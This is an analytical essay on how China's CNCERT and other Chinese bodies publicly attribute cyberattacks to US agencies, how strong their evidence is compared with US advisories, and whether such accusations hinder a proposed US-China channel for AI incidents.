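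In September 2026 the MSS published a warning about outdated antivirus software. It blamed "overseas hackers" for a theft from a research institute and "overseas anti-China hostile forces" for an attack on another organisation's email, according to Global Times' *Chinese state security authorities warn outdated antivirus software can expose systems* (2026). It named no country in either case. Washington and Beijing agreed that month to set up a channel for AI incidents, but the omission is weak evidence of restraint because the MSS often names no country in its public advice.

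### How Chinese practice changed

*China's Cyber Revenge*, an analysis by Dakota Cary republished by KBI.Media, traces the campaign to July 2021, when the United States, Britain and the European Union jointly criticised China's behaviour in cyberspace. Cary found that some Chinese companies then began to time their reports to coincide with statements from government agencies and state media. Until 2023, the reports reused old, leaked American intelligence documents. From mid-2023, in his view, China stopped offering technical evidence for its claims and made them only in state media.

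Cary was writing before CNCERT's first case, and he thought a kind of technical detail had disappeared from China's accusations. CNCERT brought it back in the January 2025 reports, which include dates, methods and addresses, though they may still fall well short of proving who was responsible.

How specific an accusation is depends at least as much on who publishes it as on when. CVERC named the NSA's hacking unit in 2022, two years before CNCERT wrote of "suspected" US intelligence agencies, so the accusations did not move steadily from suspected agencies to named units and people. The police and the MSS have blamed the NSA by name, while the Association, like CNCERT in its own two cases, referred only to US intelligence. CNCERT named the NSA in the time centre case, where the MSS had done the same. CNCERT may name an agency only when its evidence is strong enough, or it may need a more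 powerful body to go first. The public record fits both explanations, and the second would be another sign that CNCERT lacks independence.

### Why China publishes, and why Washington says little

Lin complained in August 2026 that the United States had never responded to the time centre accusation. This was nearly true, because neither the NSA nor the embassy had addressed the substance of the accusation. The NSA's refusal to confirm or deny it isn't evidence of guilt, since the agency would presumably respond the same way to a false accusation. But the refusal isn't a denial either, and spying on foreign military research is part of the NSA's job.

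Chinese officials give several reasons for publicizing their accusations. CNCERT spoke of helping other defenders. The MSS said the United States "is accusing others of what it does itself", which suggests it wanted to answer American criticism. The Foreign Ministry has used the cases to demand that the attacks stop and, in August 2026, to call for dialogue on equal terms.

The timing of many accusations is consistent with retaliation. CNCERT's December 2024 notice appeared while US officials were publicly blaming China for breaking into American telecoms companies, and CVERC's bitcoin report came about a month after the prosecutors' announcement. But US officials accuse China so often that a Chinese report published on almost any date would closely follow an American accusation.

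The delay between an attack and its publication is probably a better guide to the motive for publishing. Defenders need to hear about an attack while the hackers are still using the same tools and addresses. CNCERT published its notice about the materials institute 32 days after the last theft and the details a month later, which is fast enough to be useful. It was slower with the energy company, where the attack had begun nineteen months before the notice. The MSS published its account of the attack on the time centre at least nine months after the last intrusion it described. CVERC's bitcoin report came almost five years after the theft, too late to help LuBian protect its coins.

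## How good is the evidence in the Chinese reports?

The United States very probably does hack Chinese networks. Documents that Edward Snowden took from the NSA in 2013 described how the agency had broken into Huawei's servers. WikiLeaks published CIA hacking tools in 2017 as Vault 7, and the Shadow Brokers published tools belonging to the NSA. The US government hardly disputes that it does this kind of hacking. The Record's *China claims it caught US attempting cyberattack on national time center* notes that the government explicitly treats espionage as a legitimate part of statecraft.

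A Chinese accusation against the NSA is therefore plausible before anyone reads the evidence. This also means a dishonest agency could guess right, so a true accusation would not be strong evidence that CNCERT is honest. A foreign partner learns more by checking whether CNCERT's published evidence supports the specific accusation.

### How investigators trace an attack to a state

Investigators usually begin with what the intruder left on the victim's machines, such as login records and malicious files. They can calculate a file's *hash*, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the file. If defenders elsewhere find a file with the same hash, the same tool has reached both places, but the match doesn't show who sent it.

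The attackers' internet addresses may not show where they are. According to Global Times, they logged in to the materials institute through relays (computers that pass on commands) inside China, so the addresses were Chinese. Investigators can learn more when hackers make mistakes, such as paying for several servers from one account, but usually only the hosting company and the police can see payment records.

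Unusual code that malware shares with a known tool can help investigators identify who made it, especially while only one group has that code. The flaw the hackers used to get in is weaker evidence. *Kelli Vanderlee Testimony* (2022) describes how the American security company Mandiant saw many groups use the same flaws in Microsoft's Exchange software in early 2021, including at least five sets of hackers that it attributed to China. An investigator who relied on the flaw alone could easily have blamed the wrong group.

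The hours when hackers work can also hint at where they are based. In CVERC's 2022 case about Northwestern Polytechnical University, the hackers worked from 9 a.m. to 4 p.m. US Eastern time and never at weekends or on American holidays, according to Pekingnology's *How Beijing determines US hacked Chinese university*. SecurityWeek's *How China Pinned University Cyberattacks on NSA Hackers* adds that the Chinese investigators also relied on internet addresses, keyboard input, human errors and the tools themselves. Several weak clues can make a strong case if they are independent and the attacker didn't plant them.

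Intelligence agencies have their own sources, such as informants, intercepted calls or access to the hackers' computers. These can settle a case, but governments rarely publish them because the hackers would then learn how to avoid getting caught again.

Outsiders can search for hashes and addresses on their own. They need the malware itself to check a claim about similar code, and the login times to check a claim about working hours. If a claim rests on secret intelligence, they can only decide whether to trust the government making it.

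### The energy company report of January 2025

CNCERT's report on the energy company is fairly detailed about what the hackers did. They exported the emails of senior managers. When a mailbox was large, they took only emails from certain dates, apparently to keep the transfers small. They stole a map of the company's network and the settings of its main equipment. They deleted their traces after each visit, and checked the logs to see whether anyone was investigating them.

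CNCERT gave fewer details that others could use. It reported one intrusion on 2 May 2023 through a relay in Germany and another on 26 July through a relay in Finland, but masked the second half of both IP addresses, leaving 65,536 possibilities for each. It also masked parts of the malicious files' names and described the two Exchange flaws only by type, so a reader can't tell which fixes would have stopped the attack. The list of some of the relays at the end of the report is probably the most useful part for defenders, but other customers might have been renting the same servers by the time the report came out.

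The malware is also hard to trace from CNCERT's description. Two of the programs were a few tens of kilobytes, used Microsoft's .NET framework and had their build dates erased, a combination that would fit a great many programs.

CNCERT blamed the United States mainly because of when the attacks happened. Most came between 10 p.m. and 8 a.m. in Beijing, which was 10 a.m. to 8 p.m. on the American east coast. They fell mainly on weekdays in American time, and none came on a major American holiday. But those hours are daytime across most of the Americas, and Chinese offices are empty then, so a careful hacker anywhere might choose them. The weekday pattern doesn't show where the attackers were, but it is better evidence that they had office jobs, because a hacker who only wanted to avoid the staff would also have chosen weekends.

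The lack of attacks on American holidays is weaker evidence against the United States than it seems. CNCERT counted just over thirty attacks from May to October 2023, a period with 132 weekdays, five of them American federal holidays. If hackers had worked on thirty of those weekdays chosen at random, they would have had about a 27% chance of missing all five holidays.

Exact login times could have made the argument much stronger. American clocks went back an hour on 3 November 2024, between the first intrusions at the materials institute and the later ones. From then on, hackers working office hours in Washington would have started an hour later by Beijing time, while hackers in Brazil or Colombia would not. If CNCERT published the time of each login, outsiders could look for such shifts. Its energy report gives only dates, and the two dated intrusions were on a Tuesday and a Wednesday.

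CNCERT also noted that the hackers almost never reused a foreign relay. This suggests a careful, well-funded group, which could be any of several governments or some criminals. Nothing in the report connects the malware to a known American tool. The account of the intrusion is believable, but there is little evidence of who carried it out.

The April 2025 report on the cryptography supplier had the same weakness. Huanqiu's account of it describes attacks in the same ten-hour window, on the same weekdays and never on American holidays, and mentions 14 foreign relays. The patterns may match because the same group was responsible, or because the investigators reused an earlier argument.

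### The time centre report of October 2025

CNCERT made a much more specific case about the National Time Service Center. According to its technical report, the hackers had access to more than ten employees' phones. In September 2022 they took the login details for an office computer from a network administrator's phone. Between April and August 2023 they logged in to the computer more than 80 times through an anonymising network and explored the centre's systems.

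They then installed an early version of a program that CNCERT calls Back_eleven. It was so crude that they had to switch off the antivirus software before each use. By the spring of 2024 they had better tools. A program called eHome_0cx stayed hidden on the computer and loaded the others, Back_eleven built an encrypted tunnel to the outside, and New_Dsz_Implant stole data using 25 add-on modules. The Chinese announcement counts such modules and other malicious files among its "42 weapons", which makes the arsenal sound larger than a count of the three main programs would.

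The best evidence against the NSA is a program called New_Dsz_Implant. CNCERT found that its modular design and code details closely resembled those of DanderSpritz, an NSA platform for controlling hacked computers. The newer program hid some function names and gave its modules the names of ordinary Windows components. It could also imitate a user's clicks and logins to fool antivirus software. Its build dates were 2016–18, compared with 2012–13 for DanderSpritz.

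The Shadow Brokers published DanderSpritz in April 2017. The leak makes CNCERT's comparison easier to check, because half of the material is public, but less conclusive, because other hackers have had years to study and adapt the tool. The build dates don't settle who wrote the code, because they fall on both sides of the leak and hackers can fake them. But the leak consisted mostly of finished programs, without all of their source code, so someone outside the NSA would have had to work hard to update so many modules. If CNCERT described the code accurately, the most likely author is the NSA or someone with access to its code.

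CNCERT's other technical arguments are weaker. It found that eHome_0cx started itself by changing the same part of the Windows registry, a store of settings, as earlier NSA tools had, but many unrelated hackers do this too. CNCERT also found that the programs' encryption was different from and better than that of NOPEN, an older NSA tool. One would expect this if the NSA had improved its tools over several years, but also if a different group had written the programs. The encryption methods are standard ones that anybody can use.

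CNCERT attributes the phone hacking to Operation Triangulation, another disputed case. The Russian company Kaspersky exposed this campaign against iPhones in June 2023 but did not publicly blame a particular government. CNCERT treats the campaign as the NSA's work, but its report contains no data from the employees' phones that an outsider could compare with Kaspersky's findings.

CNCERT doesn't use working hours in its argument here, although it mentions that some intrusions took place in the early hours in Beijing. The two thefts it gives times for, on 13 June and 13 July 2024, began at 9 a.m. in Beijing, or 9 p.m. in Washington, which is outside the window in the energy case. People at the NSA may well work in shifts, but if so, office hours are weaker evidence in the other cases too. The July date also conflicts with CNCERT's statement elsewhere that this stage ended in June, so one of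 those two dates is probably a mistake.

The Chinese authorities offer the least support for their most serious accusation, that the NSA was preparing to disrupt the centre's timing system and not merely spying on it. CNCERT describes hackers reaching an authentication server and a firewall, and taking data. This access could help a saboteur, but a spy would want it too. Preparing to disrupt a country's clocks would be much more dangerous than spying on a centre that serves the armed forces, which would be normal espionage.

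CNCERT published the addresses of some of the servers that controlled the malware between August 2023 and May 2024, so companies elsewhere could search old records for them. An outside laboratory would need the malware itself to check the code comparison, but the report describes the malware without including it. CNCERT could give the files to a laboratory in a country that both governments find acceptable, and the NSA would learn little because it would already know its own tools. According to The Record, no Chinese ally or private company has backed the accusation. This weakens the accusation only slightly, because few companies would have seen the malware and American ones have little reason to expose the NSA.

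### SentinelOne's criticism and Antiy's reply

*China's Cyber Revenge*, Dakota Cary's February 2024 study for SentinelOne, is the best-known criticism of Chinese reports about American hacking. Cary examined publications by 360, Qi An Xin, Antiy and an industry body called the China Cybersecurity Industry Alliance, along with the state media coverage. He found that the companies reused leaked documents, relied on foreign research and did not publish the technical data that security companies elsewhere normally provide. For example, fewer than a third of the nearly 150 citations in the Alliance's 2023 review of American hacking were to Chinese companies.

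Publicity about alleged American hacking grew much faster than the evidence. Cary counted two mentions of the NSA in the Global Times in 2021, neither about a specific operation, and 24 in 2022 about hacking tools or operations. He claimed that technical evidence disappeared after mid-2023, and his main example was the Wuhan earthquake centre. State media cited a report on the case by CVERC and 360, but Cary could not find it on either organisation's website. He also noted that the authorities had promised to expose a secret American surveillance system but had not done so.

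SentinelOne is an American security vendor, and its customers and competitors give it reasons to be harder on Chinese companies than on American agencies. Cary also co-wrote the Atlantic Council study of China's rules on software flaws, so the two studies are not independent. But he did not claim the accusations were false. In Dark Reading's *China's Dogged Campaign to Portray Itself as Victim of US Hacking*, he said the data probably exists somewhere in China, though it might not prove the claims.

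Antiy wrote a long and rather angry reply. It accused SentinelOne of ignoring what the leaks had revealed about American hacking, and of accepting only recordings of network traffic as evidence. It also described its own original work. In 2015 it had published the methods and keys for decrypting some of the NSA's malware, and in 2016 it described NSA malware for the Linux and Solaris operating systems, which it says no one had exposed before. This is a good answer to the charge that Chinese companies only copied others, at least in Antiy's case.

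Antiy was also candid in places. It admitted that in 2010 it had misread part of Stuxnet, the malware that damaged Iran's nuclear centrifuges, and that other researchers had repeated the mistake. It recalled telling China's emergency response authorities that the United States had not made the WannaCry ransomware, although the attackers used a leaked NSA tool. A company that only wanted to please Beijing might have left that out.

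But Antiy also wrote that Chinese companies often had reports ready and were "just waiting for the opportunity to publish". Its report on an NSA tool for iPhones, for instance, came out eight days after Kaspersky's announcement about Operation Triangulation and described malware that Antiy had captured years earlier. Cary had made nearly the same point, arguing that the companies held back because of policy, not lack of skill.

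A leak can be very useful evidence, so Cary's complaint about recycled leaks needs some qualification. *Details of an NSA Hacking Operation* (Schneier, 2022) describes how Pangu Lab itself noticed a hack in 2013 and later matched it to tools that the Shadow Brokers had published, which helped it identify the culprit. 360 Digital Security Group's *美相关 APT 组织分析报告*, a report on hacking groups linked to the United States, catalogues CIA tools such as Athena, Grasshopper and AfterMidnight, whose names were already public from Vault 7. Such a catalogue shows what the CIA could do, but a new accusation also needs evidence that the tools were on a particular victim's computer.

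CNCERT's 2025 reports answer part of the criticism. The January report on the energy company does not rely on leaks. The October report comes closer to proving who was responsible, because CNCERT describes new malware and uses a leaked tool to identify the malware's makers, much as Pangu Lab did. Some journalists seem to have stopped expecting such evidence from China. The Record at first reported that the authorities had provided no evidence in the time centre case, then corrected the article to mention CNCERT's analysis.

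The claims of August 2026 fit Cary's description better. An unnamed expert told the Global Times that the NightEagle group had stolen emails from one organisation for nearly a year, and 360 said it had now identified 60 foreign hacking groups. Feng's article contains no addresses or hashes for the attacks it describes. CNCERT was not a source for the article, so it is not responsible for the return to unsupported claims.

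### The disputed sources on Volt Typhoon

CVERC's reasoning is a more serious problem than its missing data. *Volt Typhoon* (2024), the first of its three reports on the subject, argued that the American evidence against the hacking group was so weak that the group looked more like a ransomware gang or other criminals. Even if the evidence were that weak, the hackers would only be unidentified. CVERC would still need separate evidence to show that US agencies had invented the story.

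CVERC based the link to ransomware on research by two Western security companies, ThreatMon and Trellix. Weber, a researcher at the German Council on Foreign Relations, concluded in *China's attribution strategy has changed; it's time for us to catch up* (2025) that CVERC had misrepresented both companies' work. He does not quote a response from either company, so this is his own judgement. A Chinese diplomat repeated CVERC's claim in UN talks on cybersecurity in July 2024. Later that year, CVERC published another report on the group, which also appeared in German, Japanese and French.

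Misusing a source damages an agency's credibility more than withholding data does, because an agency may have honest reasons to keep data secret but has few to misstate a public document. The charge of misusing a source concerns CVERC, though, and CNCERT did not sign these reports. CNCERT would deserve some credit if it had refused to take part, but it may not have been asked.

### How an American report compares

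FBI, NSA and CNMF's *China-Linked Hacking Group QTFY Targets Military and Critical Infrastructure* (2026) shows what the United States publishes when it accuses Chinese hackers. (CNMF is the Cyber National Mission Force, a military unit under US Cyber Command.) The 36-page advisory identifies QTFY with a company in Nanjing, Xinjiuwei, and describes attempts on American targets going back to 2018. It says the hackers took data from over 300 organisations around the world in May 2024. Many of the other incidents it lists are failed attempts or scans for a way in.

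| | CNCERT on the energy company | CNCERT on the time centre | US agencies on QTFY |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internet addresses | A list of some relays; two others half masked | Some command servers | More than 300, most with dates of use |
| Malware | A general description | Comparison with a leaked NSA tool | More than 40 hashes |
| Alleged culprit | The United States | The NSA | A named Chinese company |
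| Link to a government | Working hours | Similar code | Business ties with the MSS, stated without documents |

On the day the American list came out, a bank in India could use it to search its own network for the hackers. The agencies also supplied the addresses and hashes as files that security software can read. They advised readers to investigate the addresses before blocking them, because some dated from as early as 2017 and might since have passed to other users.

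The evidence is much thinner for links to the Chinese government, the point that matters most to Beijing. The agencies state that Xinjiuwei has done business with units of the MSS, but publish no contracts, payments or messages. They also say that Chinese government personnel used QTFY's network to hide their location. They base this on unusual browser signatures from addresses in China, but don't publish the signatures or explain how they knew that the users worked for the government. They attribute their information only to "incident response and investigative techniques".

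The advisory also contains careless mistakes. The agencies give one server's address in two forms, and say they first saw another address in use in July 2027, nearly a year after the advisory came out. They also list three organisations under the same Chinese name. These mistakes don't undermine the main findings, but anyone who counts CNCERT's July slip against it should count these against the FBI and the NSA too.

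China's Foreign Ministry rejected the case the next day. Its spokesperson Lin Jian said the American statement "lacks factual evidence", according to Global Times' *US statement lacks factual evidence and turns facts on their head* (2026). This is wrong about the advisory as a whole, which includes hundreds of addresses that Chinese investigators could check, many of them more easily than anyone else. But it is a fair objection to the part about the MSS, where American officials are asking the world to trust undisclosed intelligence, just as the MSS did when it announced that it had "ironclad evidence" against the NSA.

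OODA Loop's *Beijing Takes Another Jab at the United States's Cyber Operations* suggests that Beijing may withhold data to protect its sources and methods, and may think the leaks have already made its accusations believable. CNCERT has as much reason to hide how it detects American hackers as the NSA has to hide how it watches Chinese ones. This would justify keeping some login records secret, but it is a poor reason to withhold a hash of malware that CNCERT has already described in public, because the hackers already know that CNCERT has found it.

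The American accusers also took a legal risk that CNCERT did not. The Justice Department seized domains that QTFY used, with a court's authorisation. It set out its claims in an affidavit, which Huanqiu mentioned while dismissing the case. Knowingly lying in an affidavit is a crime. The court probably heard only the government's side, so its approval does not prove that the MSS was involved. But the oath is a reason to take the government's account of the domains more seriously than a press release.

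Cary suspects that China's state secrecy laws stop its companies from publishing technical data. If he is right, CNCERT's officers may have better evidence than they can show, and the gaps in their reports are weaker evidence of dishonesty than they appear. The same laws would also be a problem for a foreign partner, because CNCERT might warn it about an attack on a Chinese AI laboratory without sharing the files needed to check the warning.

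## Do public accusations stop the two sides from working together?

CISA, CNCERT's American counterpart, also makes public accusations. On 8 September 2026 it joined the FBI and the NSA in accusing Chinese companies of copying American AI models. Seventeen days later the United States and China agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents. Public accusations evidently don't rule out cooperation, but China did suspend talks on cybersecurity over an accusation in 2014. How much a partner should worry about CNCERT's accusations also depends on why CNCERT makes them.

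### Three explanations

The harshest explanation is that CNCERT has become a propaganda outlet, and an episode from 2014 supports it. On 19 May that year, the United States charged five Chinese military officers with hacking. The same day, China's State Internet Information Office, the forerunner of the CAC, called America the biggest attacker of China's networks. It relied on CNCERT's figures, according to Xinhua's *China publishes latest data of US cyber attack* (2014). In the two months to 18 May, CNCERT had counted 2,077 servers in the United States that controlled 1.18 million infected computers in China. The count may have been accurate, but it didn't show that the American government was involved. If officials can use CNCERT's routine data in a political reply within a day, a foreign team may reasonably fear that they will use the information it shares in the same way.

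A kinder explanation is that CNCERT is doing what CISA and its allies do when they sign accusations against China. *Official Public Political Attribution of Cyber Operations* (Rupp and Paulus, 2023) compares several countries and finds that national cybersecurity agencies often publish accusations, as do foreign ministries, intelligence services and police. These agencies can have good technical reasons to do so. *Publicly attributing cyber attacks* (Egloff and Smeets, 2021) quotes Anne Neuberger, then head of the NSA's cybersecurity directorate, as saying that administrators patch a flaw faster when they hear that a foreign intelligence service is using it. CNCERT might likewise name the United States to get Chinese companies to fix their email servers.

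CNCERT may also be showing American hackers that it can catch them and will respond. Egloff's *Why Do States Publicly Attribute Cyber Intrusions?* describes this message as "we see you". The hackers then have to work out how the victim noticed them, and may have to rebuild their tools. Egloff and Smeets cite a Columbia University study of nine state-linked hacking groups, which found that exposure made the groups pause but did not deter them.

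This would explain why CNCERT's January 2025 reports give the number of gigabytes stolen but hide half of some internet addresses. The hackers could recognise their own operation from the dates and amounts, while other readers would learn less about how CNCERT traced them. If the NSA did break into the time centre, its staff can also check CNCERT's report against their own records, which nobody else can do. An accurate report should raise their opinion of CNCERT's skill.

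### What each explanation predicts

| | Propaganda outlet | Acting like CISA | Warning the hackers |
|---|---|---|---|
| When it publishes | When Beijing needs a reply | While defenders can still use the data | Soon after catching the hackers |
| What it publishes | Enough for a headline | Enough for others to search their networks | Enough for the hackers to recognise themselves |
| Routine work with foreign teams | Continues if Beijing finds it useful | Continues | Continues |
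| When relations improve | Goes quiet | Keeps publishing | Keeps publishing if the hacking continues |

CNCERT's record doesn't fit a single category. It reported the attack on the materials institute soon enough to help defenders or unsettle the hackers, but took much longer to report the one on the energy company. Its report on the time centre compared code in more detail than publicity required, but also supported an announcement by the MSS. A few weeks after that report, a CNCERT engineer spoke at APCERT's conference in Australia, a close American ally, so the accusation had not ended ordinary contact.

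CNCERT's apparent silence in 2026, a year of summits, fits the propaganda explanation best. It could also mean that CNCERT found no new case it could attribute to the United States, or that it left publication to others. CNCERT's accusations concern its government's main rival, but this is weaker evidence of propaganda because states generally accuse their adversaries, as Rupp (2024) notes in *Striking the Right Balance*.

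Egloff separates *sense-making*, or finding out what happened in an intrusion, from *meaning-making*, or influencing how others interpret it. CNCERT's engineers may investigate honestly while officials above them decide when to publish and whom to blame. This seems the most likely account of the 2025 reports. If so, a foreign partner has good reason to take CNCERT's technical findings more seriously than its claims about who was responsible.

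Egloff and Smeets are less useful for detecting dishonesty, because they assume that governments don't deliberately blame the wrong party. They do mention that competition between agencies can motivate public accusations, for reasons that have little to do with defence or diplomacy. Outsiders can't see how good an agency is at tracing hackers, so a famous case can help it win money and responsibilities from its rivals. CNCERT has several rivals, including CVERC and the MSS.

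### Would the same rule disqualify CISA?

If publicly accusing a foreign government made CNCERT an untrustworthy partner, CISA would be one too. In September 2026, CISA, the FBI and the NSA issued an advisory describing *distillation*, in which a developer trains its own model on the answers of a stronger one. According to AP's *China Hits Back at US Claims of 'Malicious' AI Distillation* (2026), the agencies said Chinese developers had done this "at an industrial scale" since at least late 2024, sending requests by several routes and sharing premium subscriptions among teams. The agencies named DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot AI and Z.ai, and said the Chinese government was probably aware.

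If thieves stole a dangerous model, CISA might also need to warn these companies, among others, through a Chinese agency. A Chinese official who applied the critics' rule would have to ignore the warning.

The critics could answer that American accusations are better founded. That is often true of the technical evidence, but critics who say this are judging agencies by the accuracy of their accusations, not by whether they make them. The fact that an agency makes accusations is very weak evidence about its reliability. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 80% of reliable agencies in rival powers publish accusations and 90% of unreliable ones do. Someone who was 50% sure that CNCERT was reliable would be 47% sure after reading one of its accusations.

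Some kinds of accusation should count for much more than others. If CNCERT used a foreign team's confidential message to accuse that team's government, few teams would write to it again. No such case is publicly known. It would also be serious if CNCERT misquoted other researchers' work, as Weber says CVERC did.

CISA often has foreign co-signers for its accusations, while CNCERT has published its own without any foreign team's signature. Egloff explains that a coalition of accusing states helps make an accusation credible when the evidence is secret. Allies can all be wrong, especially if they all rely on one country's intelligence, but each of them had a chance to object.

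### The UN norm on emergency response teams

Governments have agreed on a norm for how states should treat emergency response teams (CERTs), one of eleven norms that a United Nations (2015) group of experts recommended. States should not harm the information systems of another country's CERTs, or use their own CERTs for "malicious international activity". Battlefield medics are protected on similar terms, as long as they don't fight. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The 2015 GGE Report*, the United States had pushed for the protection of CERTs. The norm is voluntary and not legally binding.

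Publishing an accusation almost certainly doesn't breach it. A report on a website doesn't damage CISA's computers. The experts did not define malicious activity, but they were writing about the misuse of information technology, and it would be a stretch to include a press release, even a misleading one. Reporting accurately on intrusions is part of a CERT's job.

In their 2021 explanation of the norms, United Nations experts warned governments against politicising computer emergency response teams. China's internet office did something like this with CNCERT's figures in 2014. The United States arguably does it too when CISA signs an advisory about distillation, which is at least as much a commercial dispute as a security incident.

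Both expert groups also said that states should substantiate accusations of wrongful acts, but neither said how much evidence is enough or who should see it. CNCERT's energy company report does not adequately substantiate its claim about who was responsible, nor does the American advisory on QTFY adequately substantiate its link between the hackers and the MSS.

A breach would more likely happen in secret. If the NSA broke into CNCERT's own network, it would violate the first half of the norm. If the MSS used a flaw that a foreign team had reported to CNCERT to hack that team's country, China would arguably violate the second. Neither is publicly known to have happened, although the route from CNVD to the MSS makes the second a reasonable worry. The 2021 experts suggested that governments could declare that they won't use their teams maliciously, but such a declaration is easy to make, so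 it would be weak evidence about CNCERT.

The same experts also advised that a government should acknowledge a notice about an attack from its territory. They said that acknowledging the notice doesn't mean agreeing with its contents, and that the notice itself doesn't imply the government was responsible. This advice could help CNCERT answer a warning about a Chinese AI company even while China's foreign ministry is denying accusations.

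### The suspension of 2014 and the agreement of 2015

The clearest case of an accusation stopping cooperation is the indictment of the five officers. China's foreign ministry responded the same day by suspending a joint working group on cybersecurity. In *China Reacts Strongly to US Announcement of Indictment Against Chinese Personnel* (2014), the ministry's spokesperson called the charges fabricated and accused Washington of a "lack of sincerity". Much of his statement was about American surveillance, which Snowden had exposed the year before, so the indictment was probably not China's only reason for suspending the group.

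The suspension was also narrow. The ministry's statement doesn't mention CNCERT or routine requests between technical teams. *Seatbelts for Speeders* (Freeman and McFarland, 2026) notes that the two countries reached two non-binding military agreements in 2014, one on giving notice of major activities and one on safe behaviour. That November, President Xi and President Obama met in Beijing and agreed to expand cooperation in several areas (The White House, *FACT SHEET*, 2014).

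Sixteen months after the suspension, the two governments agreed on a replacement. On 16 September 2015, Obama called the alleged Chinese theft of trade secrets "an act of aggression that has to stop", according to the Congressional Research Service's *Chinese President Xi’s September 2015 State Visit*. Nine days later, he and Xi announced a cyber agreement. Each side promised to respond promptly to the other's requests about malicious activity, and not to steal business secrets online to help its own companies. The deal did not cover ordinary espionage, according to CyberScoop's *U.S. moves ahead on anti-cybercrime cooperation with Chinese*. The accusation may have helped by making a deal more urgent before Xi's visit, or both leaders may have wanted one anyway.

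The agreement created a hotline and a regular dialogue between ministers. EastWest Institute's *What Do the Obama-Xi Agreements Mean for Cyber?* named the CAC as the likely lead for China, but the minister of public security led instead. The MSS also took part, according to the outcome list in China Daily (2015), so American officials were discussing cybercrime with a ministry they suspected of hacking them. US intelligence agencies were also represented in the talks.

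Setting up the hotline took more than a year. In June 2016 the two sides agreed on its procedures and planned to test it by September (The Diplomat, 2016). They launched it in December, when they also proposed to exchange malicious internet addresses and malware samples regularly and tell each other how useful the data was. *Third U.S.-China High-Level Joint Dialogue on Cybercrime and Related Issues* (U.S. Department of Justice, 2016) lists these plans but describes no incident in which either side had used the hotline. In October 2017, after a new U.S. president had taken office, both governments said the earlier agreements were still valid (Federal Times, 2017).

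### Calls that Beijing did not take

Older hotlines have a poor record in emergencies. A presidential line dates from 1998, when President Clinton used it to ask Jiang Zemin to help dissuade Pakistan from testing nuclear weapons, according to RSIS (2023), a school of international studies in Singapore. After American aircraft accidentally bombed China's embassy in Belgrade in 1999, Jiang refused to take Clinton's call for several days. After an American spy plane and a Chinese fighter collided in 2001, China's foreign ministry took twelve hours to answer a call from the US ambassador.

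The two defence ministries agreed in 2008 to set up their own phone line. In August 2022, when Nancy Pelosi, the speaker of the House of Representatives, visited Taiwan, neither the US defence secretary nor America's top general could reach his Chinese counterpart. In February 2023 an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon that had crossed the United States, and China's defence minister declined the American call that followed. His ministry said the United States had "not created the proper atmosphere".

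The equipment on the defence line worked. Fortune's *U.S. military called China on a crisis hotline* (2023) cites David Sedney, who negotiated the line for the Pentagon. He said Chinese staff answered test calls and accepted holiday greetings. When callers raised anything more sensitive, he said, the staff replied that they would check with their leaders, and then nothing happened. The agreement also gives the other side 48 hours or more to respond to a request for a call. An AI channel that works in drills may therefore still fail when one side has something sensitive to raise.

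Analysts give several reasons for the silence. Freeman and McFarland say Beijing thinks hotlines would make the US military more willing to take risks near China, like seatbelts for a speeding driver. They add that junior Chinese officials won't talk to Americans until the leadership has settled its position, which can take days. The Jamestown Foundation's *Understanding the PRC's Selective Use of Military Hotlines* emphasises deliberate signalling, citing a Chinese scholar who says China delays calls to show resolve. On this view, Beijing answers when it fears a crisis is about to get worse. It did so in autumn 2020, when the top American general reassured his Chinese counterpart that President Trump was not about to start a conflict before the election.

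The four failures followed a bombing, a collision, a visit to Taiwan and the destruction of a balloon. None followed an accusation of hacking, so they are evidence of how China behaves in political crises, not of the effect of accusations. If the signalling account is right, Beijing would probably take a call about an AI system attacking Chinese power stations. It might not take a call about a Chinese company's model attacking American power stations, since that would sound like an accusation however it was worded.

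Lower-level hotlines may work better. Chinese and Indian officers have at least six along their disputed border, and these don't require 48 hours' notice. A line between CERTs would also connect people who know the technical facts. But CNCERT's officers would still need permission for anything politically sensitive, and there is no public record of how they behaved during the crises of 2022 and 2023.

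### The events of 2026

The United States made two major accusations against China shortly before the September summit. The first was the QTFY case of 26 August. The next day, China's foreign ministry called America the world's biggest "hacking and surveillance empire" but also asked for dialogue. The second was the distillation advisory of 8 September. China's commerce ministry then threatened "resolute countermeasures" if Washington suppressed Chinese AI companies. The foreign ministry denied the accusation but again called for cooperation.

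On 20 September the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, met China's vice-premier He Lifeng in New York and said Washington had proposed a system for the two countries to notify each other of AI incidents that threaten national security. The two sides agreed on a channel on 25 September. *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026) quotes Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University, who said such a system doesn't require strategic trust beforehand, only an acknowledgement that both countries are vulnerable. Manoj Harjani, a researcher in Singapore, thought the system was easily achievable but wondered whether anyone would use it effectively.

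Unlike in 2014, China did not walk out this time. This may be because Washington charged serving officers in 2014, whereas the distillation advisory was aimed mainly at companies. It may also be because a summit was only weeks away, or because both governments had become more worried about AI. With only one walkout to compare, nobody can tell which of these reasons mattered.

*A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents*, by Karson and Koh of the research institute IAPS, proposes a channel that would carry only technical facts about shared dangers, while governments would argue elsewhere about who was responsible. This is sensible, but some facts are hard to separate from blame. For example, a government told that a stolen model is running on servers in Shenzhen would naturally ask who put it there.

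### What so few cases can show

| Accusation | What followed |
|---|---|
| May 2014: the US charges five Chinese officers | China suspended the working group the same day |
| September 2015: Obama condemns the theft of trade secrets | A cyber agreement nine days later |
| October 2025: the MSS and CNCERT accuse the NSA | Plans for an AI dialogue seven months later |
| August and September 2026: US agencies accuse hackers and AI companies | The AI incident agreement 17 days after the second advisory |

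The agreements of 2015 and 2026 show that accusations don't always stop cooperation, but four cases are too few to tell how often they do. One breakdown in four cases is statistically compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 1% to 81%, and that range assumes the cases were picked at random, but these are famous ones. Washington has accused China many more times, and most of those accusations probably led to nothing worse than an angry statement.

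Only one of the four accusations came from China, so it is especially hard to tell how CNCERT's reports affect American willingness to cooperate. The harm may also be too gradual to appear in such a table. Egloff warns that a steady stream of accusations against the same countries can give the public a distorted picture of who hacks whom and reinforce hostility. An American official who wants to share a warning with CNCERT may then find it harder to defend the decision to Congress, even if CNCERT has done nothing new.

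The two agreements are also weaker evidence of cooperation than they look. Freeman and McFarland find that China often negotiates new crisis lines after a confrontation and then rarely uses them in the next one. A government that only wanted a successful summit could have signed in September 2026 without intending to answer its AI line. CISA could learn more by sending CNCERT a routine phishing report the day after the next public accusation and comparing the response time with that in a quieter month.

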